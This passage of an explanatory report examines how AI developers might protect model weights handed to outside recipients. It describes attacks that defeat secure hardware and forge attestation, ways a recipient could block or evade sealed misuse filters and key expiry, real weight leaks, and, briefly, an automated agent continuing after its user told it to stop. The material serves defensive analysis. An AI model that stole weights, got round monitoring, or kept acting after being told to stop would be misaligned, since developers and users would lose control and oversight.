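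If that data were the decryption key, the bank could open the whole file. The Weight Custody Manifest is meant to prevent this kind of substitution by tying the report to a key that belongs to a single start of the virtual machine. It may succeed where attested TLS failed, but after seven failed attempts a developer would want independent experts to review the method before relying on it.

### The person who owns the building

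The designers of secure hardware mainly had cloud customers in mind. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the technology can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute. Customers still have to trust the provider not to open the server and attach equipment to it. A developer that gives the bank an encrypted copy has to trust the bank in the same way, even though the encryption is supposed to keep the bank from reading the copy.

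In 2025 and 2026, several teams attacked secure hardware with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the computer. The two software attacks above are included for comparison.

| Attack | Equipment | Processors | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | $50 to $1,000 | Older Intel server chips with DDR4 memory | Tapped or tampered with memory traffic and defeated attestation |
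| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Newer Intel and AMD server chips with DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Intel and AMD server chips with DDR5 memory | Took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation on Intel, with a more limited effect on AMD |
| Attack on Milan (2026) | None, software only | AMD EPYC Milan | Extracted the root secret and forged attestation |
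| Mior (2026) | None, software only | AMD chips with SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected memory or forged attestation |

The prices for the first pair come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Researchers had estimated that equipment for watching a server's memory would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the bank's administrators already have.

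In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a fully updated, officially trusted Intel server, which let them sign reports for machines with no protection. Their demonstrations targeted other secrets, such as the settings of a system that assembles Ethereum blocks, but a key broker would accept the same forged reports. The broker would then send the model's decryption key to an unprotected virtual machine, and the bank could read every weight without extracting any from protected memory.

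The attack also defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a graphics processor. Chuang and colleagues presented a valid report from a graphics processor in a different computer as their own, together with their forged Intel report. They passed Nvidia's check while running a language model chat program without any protection. The graphics processor's report evidently does not prove which machine the processor is in, so it is only as trustworthy as the central processor's report.

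### A cheaper successor

The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, exploits a different gap. Server chips can check that data in memory are properly encrypted but not that they are the latest version. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that blocks new data on the way to memory, so the processor keeps using the old data. For example, if a protected virtual machine changes a permission from "allowed" to "forbidden" and the change never reaches memory, the processor later reads "allowed" and accepts it because it is correctly encrypted.

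On Intel TDX, this was enough to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which exposes its contents, and to forge attestation reports. The earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop's board is compact, works at full speed and takes minutes to install. An attacker also needs control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers have published the design and code, and that a simple software update can't fix the flaw because it is in the hardware.

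### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results, but say they never promised protection against someone with physical access to the machine. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists the affected processors, up to the Xeon 6. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

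This is consistent with what the manufacturers had published before, but many people who buy or sell services based on these chips have not understood it. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes exaggerated promises by companies large and small. A developer that delivers an encrypted copy to a customer's building would be relying on protection that the manufacturers explicitly decline to guarantee.

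Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory, so waiting for a repair to existing machines won't help. As a workaround, the researchers suggest that the broker either verify that the server is in a secure data centre or accept only individual processors that it knows to be in safe places.

Both measures help against outsiders. If the developer records the identity of the bank's processors, a criminal who steals the encrypted file can't unlock it with an attestation key from another server. The measures don't protect against the bank itself, which can physically open the approved server in its approved location. A data centre run by a third party would be safer, but the bank doesn't allow customer records to leave its own data centre. The developer therefore has to rely on ordinary physical security, such as locked cages, seals, cameras and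 inspections.

That may be enough for some recipients. An attacker needs both control of a server's software and physical access to it, and a well-run bank can give these to different people. The management of a regulated bank also has a lot to lose if investigators find an interposer in its server room. A recipient whose management wants the weights, or a government that can order its staff to cooperate, faces neither obstacle, and the equipment costs far less than a single graphics processor.

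### Inside the graphics processor

Most of the weights are kept in the graphics processor's own memory, and sources disagree about whether Nvidia encrypts them there. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted throughout, including in that memory. Jain and colleagues write that Nvidia encrypts the links to the processor and controls which software may read its memory, but that the weights are unencrypted there. They argue that encrypting them would slow the model too much.

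Jain and colleagues are more likely to be right, because they discuss this point specifically, while Asad and Grunseid mention it in passing and tested no security properties. The small slowdowns in the table also fit Jain and colleagues' account, though fast encryption circuits could explain them too. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone who connected equipment directly to the memory could read the weights. This would be much harder than using the interposers above, because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor rather than in a removable module.

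Outsiders have trouble settling such questions. IBM Research's *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, very complex and difficult to inspect. No one has published an attack on the processor itself, but that is less reassuring than it would be if many researchers had been able to study the design.

### Approved software

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the fingerprint will still match and the broker will release the key. Software for running language models is large and changes often, and it includes drivers and libraries that neither the bank nor the developer wrote. After each update, the developer has to examine the new version and add its fingerprint to the approved list. If the developer is slow to do this, the bank could be left running software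 with known flaws.

Debugging tools are a particular danger because they show programmers what is in memory. Nvidia disables detailed performance tracing on protected graphics processors for this reason. The DDRop attack worked on Intel hardware partly because it turned a debugging feature back on.

Even a program with no flaws would expose the model's last layer to the attack by Carlini and colleagues if it returned full lists of scores, so the developer should approve only software that returns text. The bank can still train another model on that text, as it can with hosted access.

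A running program can also leak information through patterns in its activity, even if no approved function reveals that information. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, an attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights in 2024 by observing changes in encrypted memory. AMD has since added a feature to its Zen 5 chips that hides the encrypted contents from other software on the server, but it does not protect against an interposer. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to take secret keys from a protected virtual machine on Zen 5 chips.

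If the software is secure, the developer also controls whether the bank can alter the model. The bank can fine-tune it only if the approved program has a function for that, and the developer can approve a version without one. An attacker who can write to protected memory, as Mior allows, could also bypass that restriction.

### People with keys

An encrypted copy moves much of the risk from the bank back to the developer and its suppliers. Someone at the developer can read the decryption key or add a fingerprint to the approved list. The chip makers hold the root keys that make their signatures trustworthy, and anyone with one of those keys could vouch for a machine that doesn't exist. The broker couldn't detect this because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it came from an authorised chip or from an attacker who had extracted the key.

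*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own. The same principle applies to the broker. A developer could keep the decryption key in a device that never displays it and require two employees to approve each new fingerprint. The developer could also encrypt each recipient's copy with a different key, so that one leaked key opens only one file, although every file contains the same weights.

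The chip maker is outside the developer's control. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure method to check the signatures on microcode, the instructions that govern a chip's behavior. An attacker could load malicious microcode on a server protected by SEV-SNP. The mistake had an effect similar to a leak by an employee, since the processor accepted instructions that AMD had never approved.

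### CloakLM, an additional layer

CloakLM, presented by Jain and colleagues in June 2026, makes stolen memory contents harder to use. Programs for running language models normally store the weights in large continuous blocks, in the order the model uses them. Someone who copies the contents of a graphics processor's memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters each one across memory in two-megabyte pieces, which it can rearrange while the model runs. It also sends meaningless traffic over the link to the processor, which slows down anyone copying data over that link.

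For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the share of weights stored in continuous blocks from 91 to 2 per cent. When models ran on ordinary software, Jain and colleagues could rebuild parts of models as large as 11 gigabytes from a memory dump in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they failed within the same time even at 64 megabytes. CloakLM did not measurably slow the answers. The test of an attack on the link was less realistic, because the researchers simulated the captured traffic instead of tapping a real connection.

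Jain and colleagues claim only to make rebuilding the model as expensive as training an equivalent one, not to keep the weights secret. The tests don't quite establish this, because the simulated thief only tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known answer. CloakLM moves the weights without changing them, and a two-megabyte piece holds about a million weights at two bytes each. If the developer had made its model from a public one, a thief could compare each piece with the public weights, as the attackers in the previous section did with shuffled columns.

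CloakLM also assumes that the computer running the model is trustworthy, because that computer keeps the map of where the pieces are. It would be useless on an ordinary server in the bank's data centre, since the administrators could read the map. Inside a protected virtual machine, it could add some protection, for example against someone who found a way to read the graphics processor's memory directly. But an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine with DDRop or Mior gets the map too.

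### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption avoids the hardware problem because the computer calculates on encrypted numbers and never decrypts them. In a toy version, the secret key is 101, and the key's owner encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of 101 to it. The number 3 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 4 might become 4 + 5 × 101 = 509. Someone without the key can add the two encrypted numbers to get 1,219 or multiply them to get 361,390. The owner divides each result by 101 and gets remainders of 7 and 12, the sum and product of 3 and 4.

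The toy version is easy to break. Real schemes add small random errors to the encrypted numbers, which make the key practically impossible to find. The errors grow with every calculation, so the computer has to reduce them from time to time before they make the answer wrong. Reducing them takes up much of the computation.

In any such scheme, whoever holds the key can unlock the answer, so it matters whose key is used. Usually the customer encrypts a prompt with its own key and sends it to the developer. The developer runs its readable weights on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can open. This would be another way to solve the bank's original problem, because the bank could use a hosted model without revealing its customers' records, and the weights would never leave the developer.

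Hiding the weights from the bank requires the opposite arrangement. The developer encrypts the weights with its own key, and the bank runs them on its unencrypted prompts. The answer is also encrypted with the developer's key, so the bank has to ask the developer to decrypt it. The bank could keep the answer private by adding a secret number before sending it and subtracting that number after decryption. But then the developer couldn't see what it was decrypting, and the bank could submit a disguised piece of the encrypted weights instead. To prevent this, the developer would need proof that each request contains an answer the model actually produced, which would require more computation.

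Encrypting the weights also slows the calculation itself, because every layer after the first has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights. This generally takes considerably more work than multiplying encrypted numbers by ordinary ones, which is what the computer does when the prompt is encrypted but the weights are readable.

Belfort's Bel-0, released in November 2026, runs a model with eight billion weights at about 1.7 tokens a second on eight B200 processors, so a 500-token answer takes about five minutes. The unprotected eight-billion-weight model in Saini and colleagues' tests produced 240 tokens a second, which is roughly 140 times as fast, although the hardware was different. If the time per token grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 405 billion weights would take about 30 seconds per token on Belfort's hardware.

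This is still rapid progress. In 2024 Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times and noted that even recognising a handwritten digit took minutes. But five minutes per answer is far too slow for a bank that wants to search millions of lines of payment software. Chrapek and colleagues also noted that homomorphic encryption doesn't by itself prove that the computer did the right calculation, whereas secure hardware can detect at least some kinds of tampering.

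### Programs that run but can't be read

Program obfuscation would be more convenient for the bank, if it worked. The developer would turn the model into a scrambled program that gives readable answers without a key but doesn't let anyone recover the weights.

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve ideal obfuscation for every program. Ideal obfuscation means that someone who has the scrambled program can learn nothing beyond what they could learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. The proof uses programs built to output a secret when given a working copy of their own code. Anyone who holds the scrambled program has such a copy, however well it is scrambled, while someone who can only send inputs does not.

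Obfuscating a language model may still be possible despite this result. The proof uses programs specially built to defeat obfuscation, unlike language models, and a method that fails for those programs could work for others. The proof also doesn't rule out weaker guarantees. One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that if two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, nobody can tell which one the developer scrambled. Cryptographers have since built methods that provide this guarantee under well-studied assumptions, but the methods are far too slow for a language model, and the guarantee doesn't necessarily keep the weights hidden.

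A perfectly obfuscated model would also still work. The bank couldn't read its weights, but it could copy the program, give it to others and keep using it after the contract ended.

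## Overseeing use and withdrawing access once a copy has left

Encrypting a model's weights keeps people from reading them, but anyone with access to the copy can still misuse it. If a bank employee used the bank's copy to plan an attack on another company, the encryption would neither prevent this nor reveal it to the developer. The developer therefore needs separate mechanisms to oversee use and withdraw access. Oversight also conflicts with the bank's reason for wanting its own copy, which was to keep its data away from outsiders, including the developer.

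### Processing that the provider can't see

The Canadian developer Cohere sells Model Vault, a service that runs its models on machines dedicated to a single customer. On 16 September 2026 Cohere added an encrypted tier, as Kerner reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). The machines combine Intel or AMD secure hardware with Nvidia processors in their protected mode. A customer's request stays encrypted until it reaches the protected area, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. According to Manoj Govindassamy, who runs this part of Cohere's business, nobody, including Cohere and the cloud provider, can see customer data. Each answer comes with an attestation report that the customer can check.

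This is still hosted access, so Cohere can end the service. But if Govindassamy is right, Cohere can't read what customers send, whether it's a medical record or a request for malicious code. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs its models, so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. Software that exports nothing can't report misuse, unless its designers add a channel for doing so and tell customers about it.

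Some large companies will limit their use of a good model to protect this kind of privacy. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic began to retain more data, according to reports that Kerner cites. Sealed processing still requires trust, however. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, points out that users still depend on the hardware maker, outside network operators and whatever system monitors for abuse.

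### Why developers want to keep requests

With Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The rule now covers every Fable and Mythos model, including those used through a cloud partner, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company predicted that the change would be unpopular with customers and could hurt its business. It still considered the change essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

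Someone with access to the bank's account might ask on Monday how a rival's payment system handles logins, on Wednesday which versions of it have known flaws, and on Friday for a script that tests for one of those flaws. A filter that checks each request separately may pass all three. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which requests that each look like ordinary research together turn out to be an attempted cyberattack.

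Stored requests also help to catch thieves, because often the only sign of a stolen key is a change in how the account is used. The same records can expose people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or divide a task among several accounts. They can also reveal faults in the model itself, such as an automated agent continuing after its user has told it to stop.

### How Private Safety Processing works

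OpenAI allows approved business customers to use its models under zero data retention, which means that it doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing them. Customers who want GPT-6 Cyber on these terms must set up Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began to roll out on 22 September 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the purpose, and Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, summarises the technical guide. The system works roughly as follows:

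1. Automated filters check each exchange on its own, as before.
2. If a filter refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look at related exchanges together.
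5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, and can act against the account. The customer gets the full alert.

OpenAI's staff don't see the content even after an alert, unless it is an image that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI keeps those images for manual review because the law requires it to report them. A customer who thinks the system has made a mistake can investigate with its own records and send some of them to OpenAI.

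The records still exist, but the customer now stores them. This improves privacy, particularly if the customer also manages the encryption keys, because OpenAI then can't open a record with its own key alone. But it also gives a dishonest customer some control over the evidence, although OpenAI's index should at least show that a record has disappeared.

Sampling could be a weakness. If the rule stores 5 per cent of exchanges that no filter has referred, the chance that it stores all three requests in the payment example is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. The system would need a filter to refer most of the requests, or have to find the pattern from other traces.

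Anthropic has developed a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of traffic. Alerts go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The system was in beta testing by late November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

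These systems leave investigation to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they will have to staff the alert queue. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research likewise argues that zero retention in OpenAI's system moves the burden of gathering evidence without removing it. A bank is well placed to investigate a junior employee or a thief with a stolen password, but if the suspect manages the security team, the alert may go to the wrong person.

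Both developers can also withdraw zero retention. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. It can then keep exchanges that its filters flag and have staff read them if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Anthropic offers some customers zero retention on the Fable models until its new system is ready, but it can withdraw this, including in response to misuse. A developer can change its terms this way because it runs the model. Once it has delivered a copy, it can oversee its use only as far as the software in that copy allows.

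### A filter inside the sealed copy

OpenAI is trying to combine sealed processing with monitoring on its own servers. On 25 November 2026 it announced a trial of Private Inference, which processes prompts in isolated hardware that OpenAI can't see into (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026). Private Inference is part of the same package as Private Safety Processing. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues that encryption and attestation can strengthen safeguards as well as privacy.

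The same idea could work for an encrypted copy in the bank's data centre. The approved software would contain the model, a filter and a small alarm program. Because the attestation fingerprint covers all of it, the bank couldn't remove the filter and still get the decryption key. The filter could check every request, block some, cap the number of answers per day and keep a sealed log to compare requests over time. If the filter found misuse, the alarm program would send the developer its category and severity, but none of the text.

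The bank would want proof that nobody can smuggle its data out through the alarms. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, there are 64 possible alarms, so each one carries six bits, fewer than the eight normally used to store a letter of text. A thousand alarms a day could still carry 750 bytes, enough for a few customer records. The bank should therefore insist on a daily limit and inspect the program that sends the alarms.

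The developer worries instead that the bank, which controls the network, can block the alarms. The software could send a message every hour, even when there is nothing to report, and stop answering queries if it doesn't receive a signed reply. This works as long as the secure hardware isn't compromised, but the bank then can't use the model without a connection.

Even a filter that nobody can remove can check only one organisation's prompts. Anthropic could see Alibaba's copying campaign partly because thousands of accounts sent similar prompts. If an attacker split the payment example between two banks with sealed copies, neither filter would have the whole pattern. The copies could send fingerprints of suspicious prompts to the developer for comparison, but then each bank would be sending out information derived from its data.

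The developer also can no longer have a person read a doubtful request. Take the bank from an earlier section, whose engineers send 20,000 requests a day. If the filter wrongly flags one request in a thousand, it raises 20 false alarms a day, or 100 in a working week. If it also flags one real case that week, the developer sees a list of 101 entries, only one of them genuine, and each entry is only a label such as "cyber, high severity". The developer must either trust the bank's explanation or punish an honest customer for the filter's mistakes.

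Filters also go out of date. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, a developer with a hosted model can change its filters for everyone within hours. With a sealed copy, the bank has to install the new filter itself. Banks normally test updates before installing them, and a bank that wants to misuse the model has good reason to delay. It can also try thousands of jailbreaks on the old filter. If the software reports only a count of blocked requests, the developer may not be able to tell these attempts from clumsy but honest use.

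The compromise is still worth having when the developer broadly trusts the recipient, because it stops obvious misuse by individual employees and leaves a record for the bank's own investigators. It is a poor substitute for hosted monitoring if the developer mainly fears the recipient itself, which could attack the hardware and remove the filter along with the other protections.

### Keys that expire

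The Weight Custody Manifest, the open standard for releasing keys, lets a developer withdraw access if the agreed conditions change, according to Pogorelec. But if the developer stops trusting the bank, refusing to issue new keys won't disable weights that the bank's machine has already decrypted. If the model needs a key from the developer only when it starts, the bank can keep it running indefinitely by never restarting the machine.

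The usual solution is to make the key temporary. The approved software erases the weights from memory when the key expires, unless the developer has renewed it. Suppose the bank receives a 30-day key and the developer revokes it on day 3. If the bank's machine is online, the software can detect the revocation at its next check and stop. If the bank has disconnected the machine, the revocation doesn't reach the software, which keeps running for another 27 days until the key expires.

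A shorter key reduces this period but also reduces how long the bank can manage without a connection. Two simple formulas describe the trade-off:

longest use after revocation = life of the key

shortest outage that stops the model = life of the key − time between renewals

Use continues longest after revocation when the developer revokes access just after a renewal. The shortest outage that can interrupt use is one that begins just before a renewal is due.

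| Life of the key | Renewed every | Longest use after revocation | Shortest outage that stops the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day | 30 days | 29 days |
| 7 days | Day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 24 hours | Hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 55 minutes |

No choice of numbers allows both a quick shutdown for the developer and a long period of independence for the bank. A bank that uses the model to search old code for flaws could probably manage with a 24-hour key, because a day's delay would do little harm. One that relied on it to stop fraudulent payments would need a longer-lasting key, or a second model to fall back on.

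The developer can also enforce updates by renewing keys only for software with the latest filter. If keys last 30 days, software with the old filter can run for at most 30 days after the developer stops renewing its keys, as long as the secure hardware works.

### Clocks and sites without a connection

An expiring key is useless if the bank can set the clock back, so the software can't rely on the server's date. It could instead get a signed time from the developer when it starts, then measure elapsed time with a protected counter in the processor. This works well for a machine that can contact the developer at every start.

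Access is harder to withdraw at an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks. The bank could save the machine's state on day 1 and restore it on day 29. The restored software would then read a genuine, properly encrypted record showing 29 days left on its key. The DDRop attack exploited a similar weakness in server memory.

One defence is a separate chip with a counter that can only go up. The software raises the counter every hour and refuses to start from a record with a lower number. But the counter measures running time rather than calendar time, so a 30-day key becomes permission to run for 720 hours, which the site could spread over a year by switching the machine off between jobs. The developer might accept that, since it still limits total use. The developer would also have to trust another piece of hardware in the recipient's building.

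A courier can renew keys at an air-gapped site by bringing a signed file every month. This is slow but workable, and the courier could also inspect the machine during the visit. A recipient that turns the courier away can use the model only until the current key expires.

Recipients have good reasons to dislike these controls. A model can stop working because of a broken cable, a fault at the developer, a commercial dispute or a government order like the one that led Anthropic to shut down its hosted models in June 2026. The bank could reasonably ask for a contract that allows immediate revocation only for specified security reasons and requires 90 days' notice otherwise. It could also ask a third party to hold a renewal key in case the developer goes bankrupt. Each of these protections weakens the developer's power to withdraw access, and the key could also leak from the third party.

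### Who decides on a classified network

Military and intelligence agencies have stronger reasons than a bank to keep a supplier from seeing their work or switching off their tools. In November 2024 Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude in a classified environment hosted by Amazon. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out over how the department could use Claude.

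Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he refused to allow the company's models to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

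Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied publicly the next day that the department must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, had already said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

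Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who may rule out the two uses than about the uses themselves. The department has a strong argument that elected officials, courts and Congress should set limits on the armed forces, and a commander can't negotiate with a supplier in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's best reply is that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, as long as it says so beforehand. The department is then free to buy from someone else, but that freedom doesn't by itself justify penalising the supplier.

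The parties in the court case also disputed what Anthropic could do after delivering its model. The government argued that the company might disable or alter its model during military operations. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, denied this in a sworn declaration. He said that Anthropic had no remote kill switch, couldn't see what military users typed and could update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

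If he was right, Anthropic lacked the power that the government feared and couldn't check compliance with the limits it was defending. Training the model to refuse might block some requests, but a model asked to summarise location records can't easily distinguish those of foreign soldiers from those of American citizens. Anthropic would have to rely mainly on the contract, and on the department to report its own breaches. Anthropic's main practical leverage would be to withhold the next model, which matters because models become outdated within months.

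On 28 February, OpenAI published the terms of a different agreement with the department. It accepted all lawful uses, with written limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. This gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had, according to Ramasamy. But if the department considers a use lawful and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI still has to rely on the contract or stop the service, and the department said it could not accept that kind of interruption from Anthropic.

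## Leaks by recipients and how a leaked copy is traced

Expiring keys and sealed filters control only the copies that stay inside approved hardware. If someone takes readable weights out, the developer can try to find out whose copy leaked and hold that recipient to its contract. Meta and Mistral have both dealt publicly with such leaks after giving outsiders readable weights. Unlike with Mythos Preview, closing an account could not end the leak.

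### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply to download LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights. It approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, and gave those it approved the complete weights. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's code page for LLaMA, alongside the application form.

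Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files still contained a unique identifier that Meta had added to trace leakers. If so, Meta could have known very quickly whose copy it was. Days later, the magazine had seen no action from Meta, and the link still worked. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, according to *Facebook's powerful large language model leaks online* (Vice).

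In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved for access to LLaMA, what it had done to prevent a leak and whether it had sent takedown notices since. They also wrote that LLaMA would produce a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. Nobody could recall the copies of LLaMA already in circulation, and Meta could not add such refusals to them.

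### Mistral's "Miqu"

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Word spread through 4chan, and people guessed it came from Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model.

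The leaked file was a quantised version, meaning that Mistral had stored each weight with less precision to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. This also made it easier for strangers to use. Mensch described the file as watermarked but did not say what the mark was, or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. Mistral could say what kind of recipient had leaked the model, which Meta never announced, but like Meta it could not get the model back.

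### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose each recipient has the same yearly chance *p* of leaking the weights, and one recipient's leak has nothing to do with another's. With *n* recipients,

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Yearly chance for each recipient | 12 recipients | 50 recipients | 100 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
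| 1% | 11% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 46% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The percentages in the first column are assumptions, since two famous leaks are too few to estimate a rate from. The risk also accumulates across recipients and years. If each of 12 recipients has a 1 per cent chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak over three years is about 30 per cent.

Consumer software is the extreme case. An app that runs a model on a phone has to deliver the weights to every phone. Even if the file is encrypted, any owner can try to extract the weights once the phone decrypts them. With a million copies, keeping the yearly chance of a leak below 1 per cent would require each owner to have less than about a one in 100 million chance of leaking the weights that year. A developer should put a model on phones only if it could accept the weights being published.

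The assumption of independence is doubtful because recipients buy from the same suppliers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, gives several examples of attacks through suppliers in its study of how to protect model weights. In 2022 a criminal group used one of Okta's vendors to break into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and gained access to 366 of those companies. The SolarWinds attack spread through a supplier to Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and parts of the US government.

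Shared suppliers can raise or lower the chance of at least one leak. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of a leak. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63 per cent. If half of each bank's risk comes from a supplier they all use, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, because many of the leaks would happen together. This helps the developer, since one leaked copy does nearly as much damage as a hundred.

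A supplier with access to many copies is a more attractive target than any single bank. If 12 banks each have a 1 per cent risk of a leak and share a supplier with a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one leak rises from 11 to 20 per cent. The developer can reduce this danger by forbidding recipients to give suppliers access to the machines that hold the weights, although many banks would find it hard to run their data centres under that rule.

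### RAND's security levels

RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, an access log |
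| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Secure hardware, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

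RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve security level 5 (SL5). Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

SL2 would not have been enough for either Meta's or Mistral's recipients, because it does not cover insiders. The Miqu leaker was an employee of an approved customer. An insider can leak without being greedy or disgruntled. RAND warns that a spy can hide their identity and tailor their pitch to an employee's beliefs. For example, a spy might tell an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive that a leak would make the companies more open.

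One SL3 measure limits how fast data can leave a machine that holds the weights. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour, which is plenty for text. At that rate, copying a 405-gigabyte model would take about 115 years. A thief could compress the model first, as Mistral did with Miqu, so RAND advises assuming four bits per weight, which halves the time to 58 years. RAND also advises assuming the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which leaves about six years.

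The experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work. In the data centre of a recipient such as a bank, a limit could stop an employee from copying the file, but management could order the limit removed unless secure hardware enforced it.

### Whether recipients can match the developer

RAND's levels are meant for AI developers, but the settings it considered include delivery to a separate organisation that runs its own copy of the model. RAND lists stealing a less secure copy as one way to get the weights of an otherwise well-protected company. If a developer meets SL4 and gives a readable copy to a bank that meets SL2, a thief will target the bank's copy.

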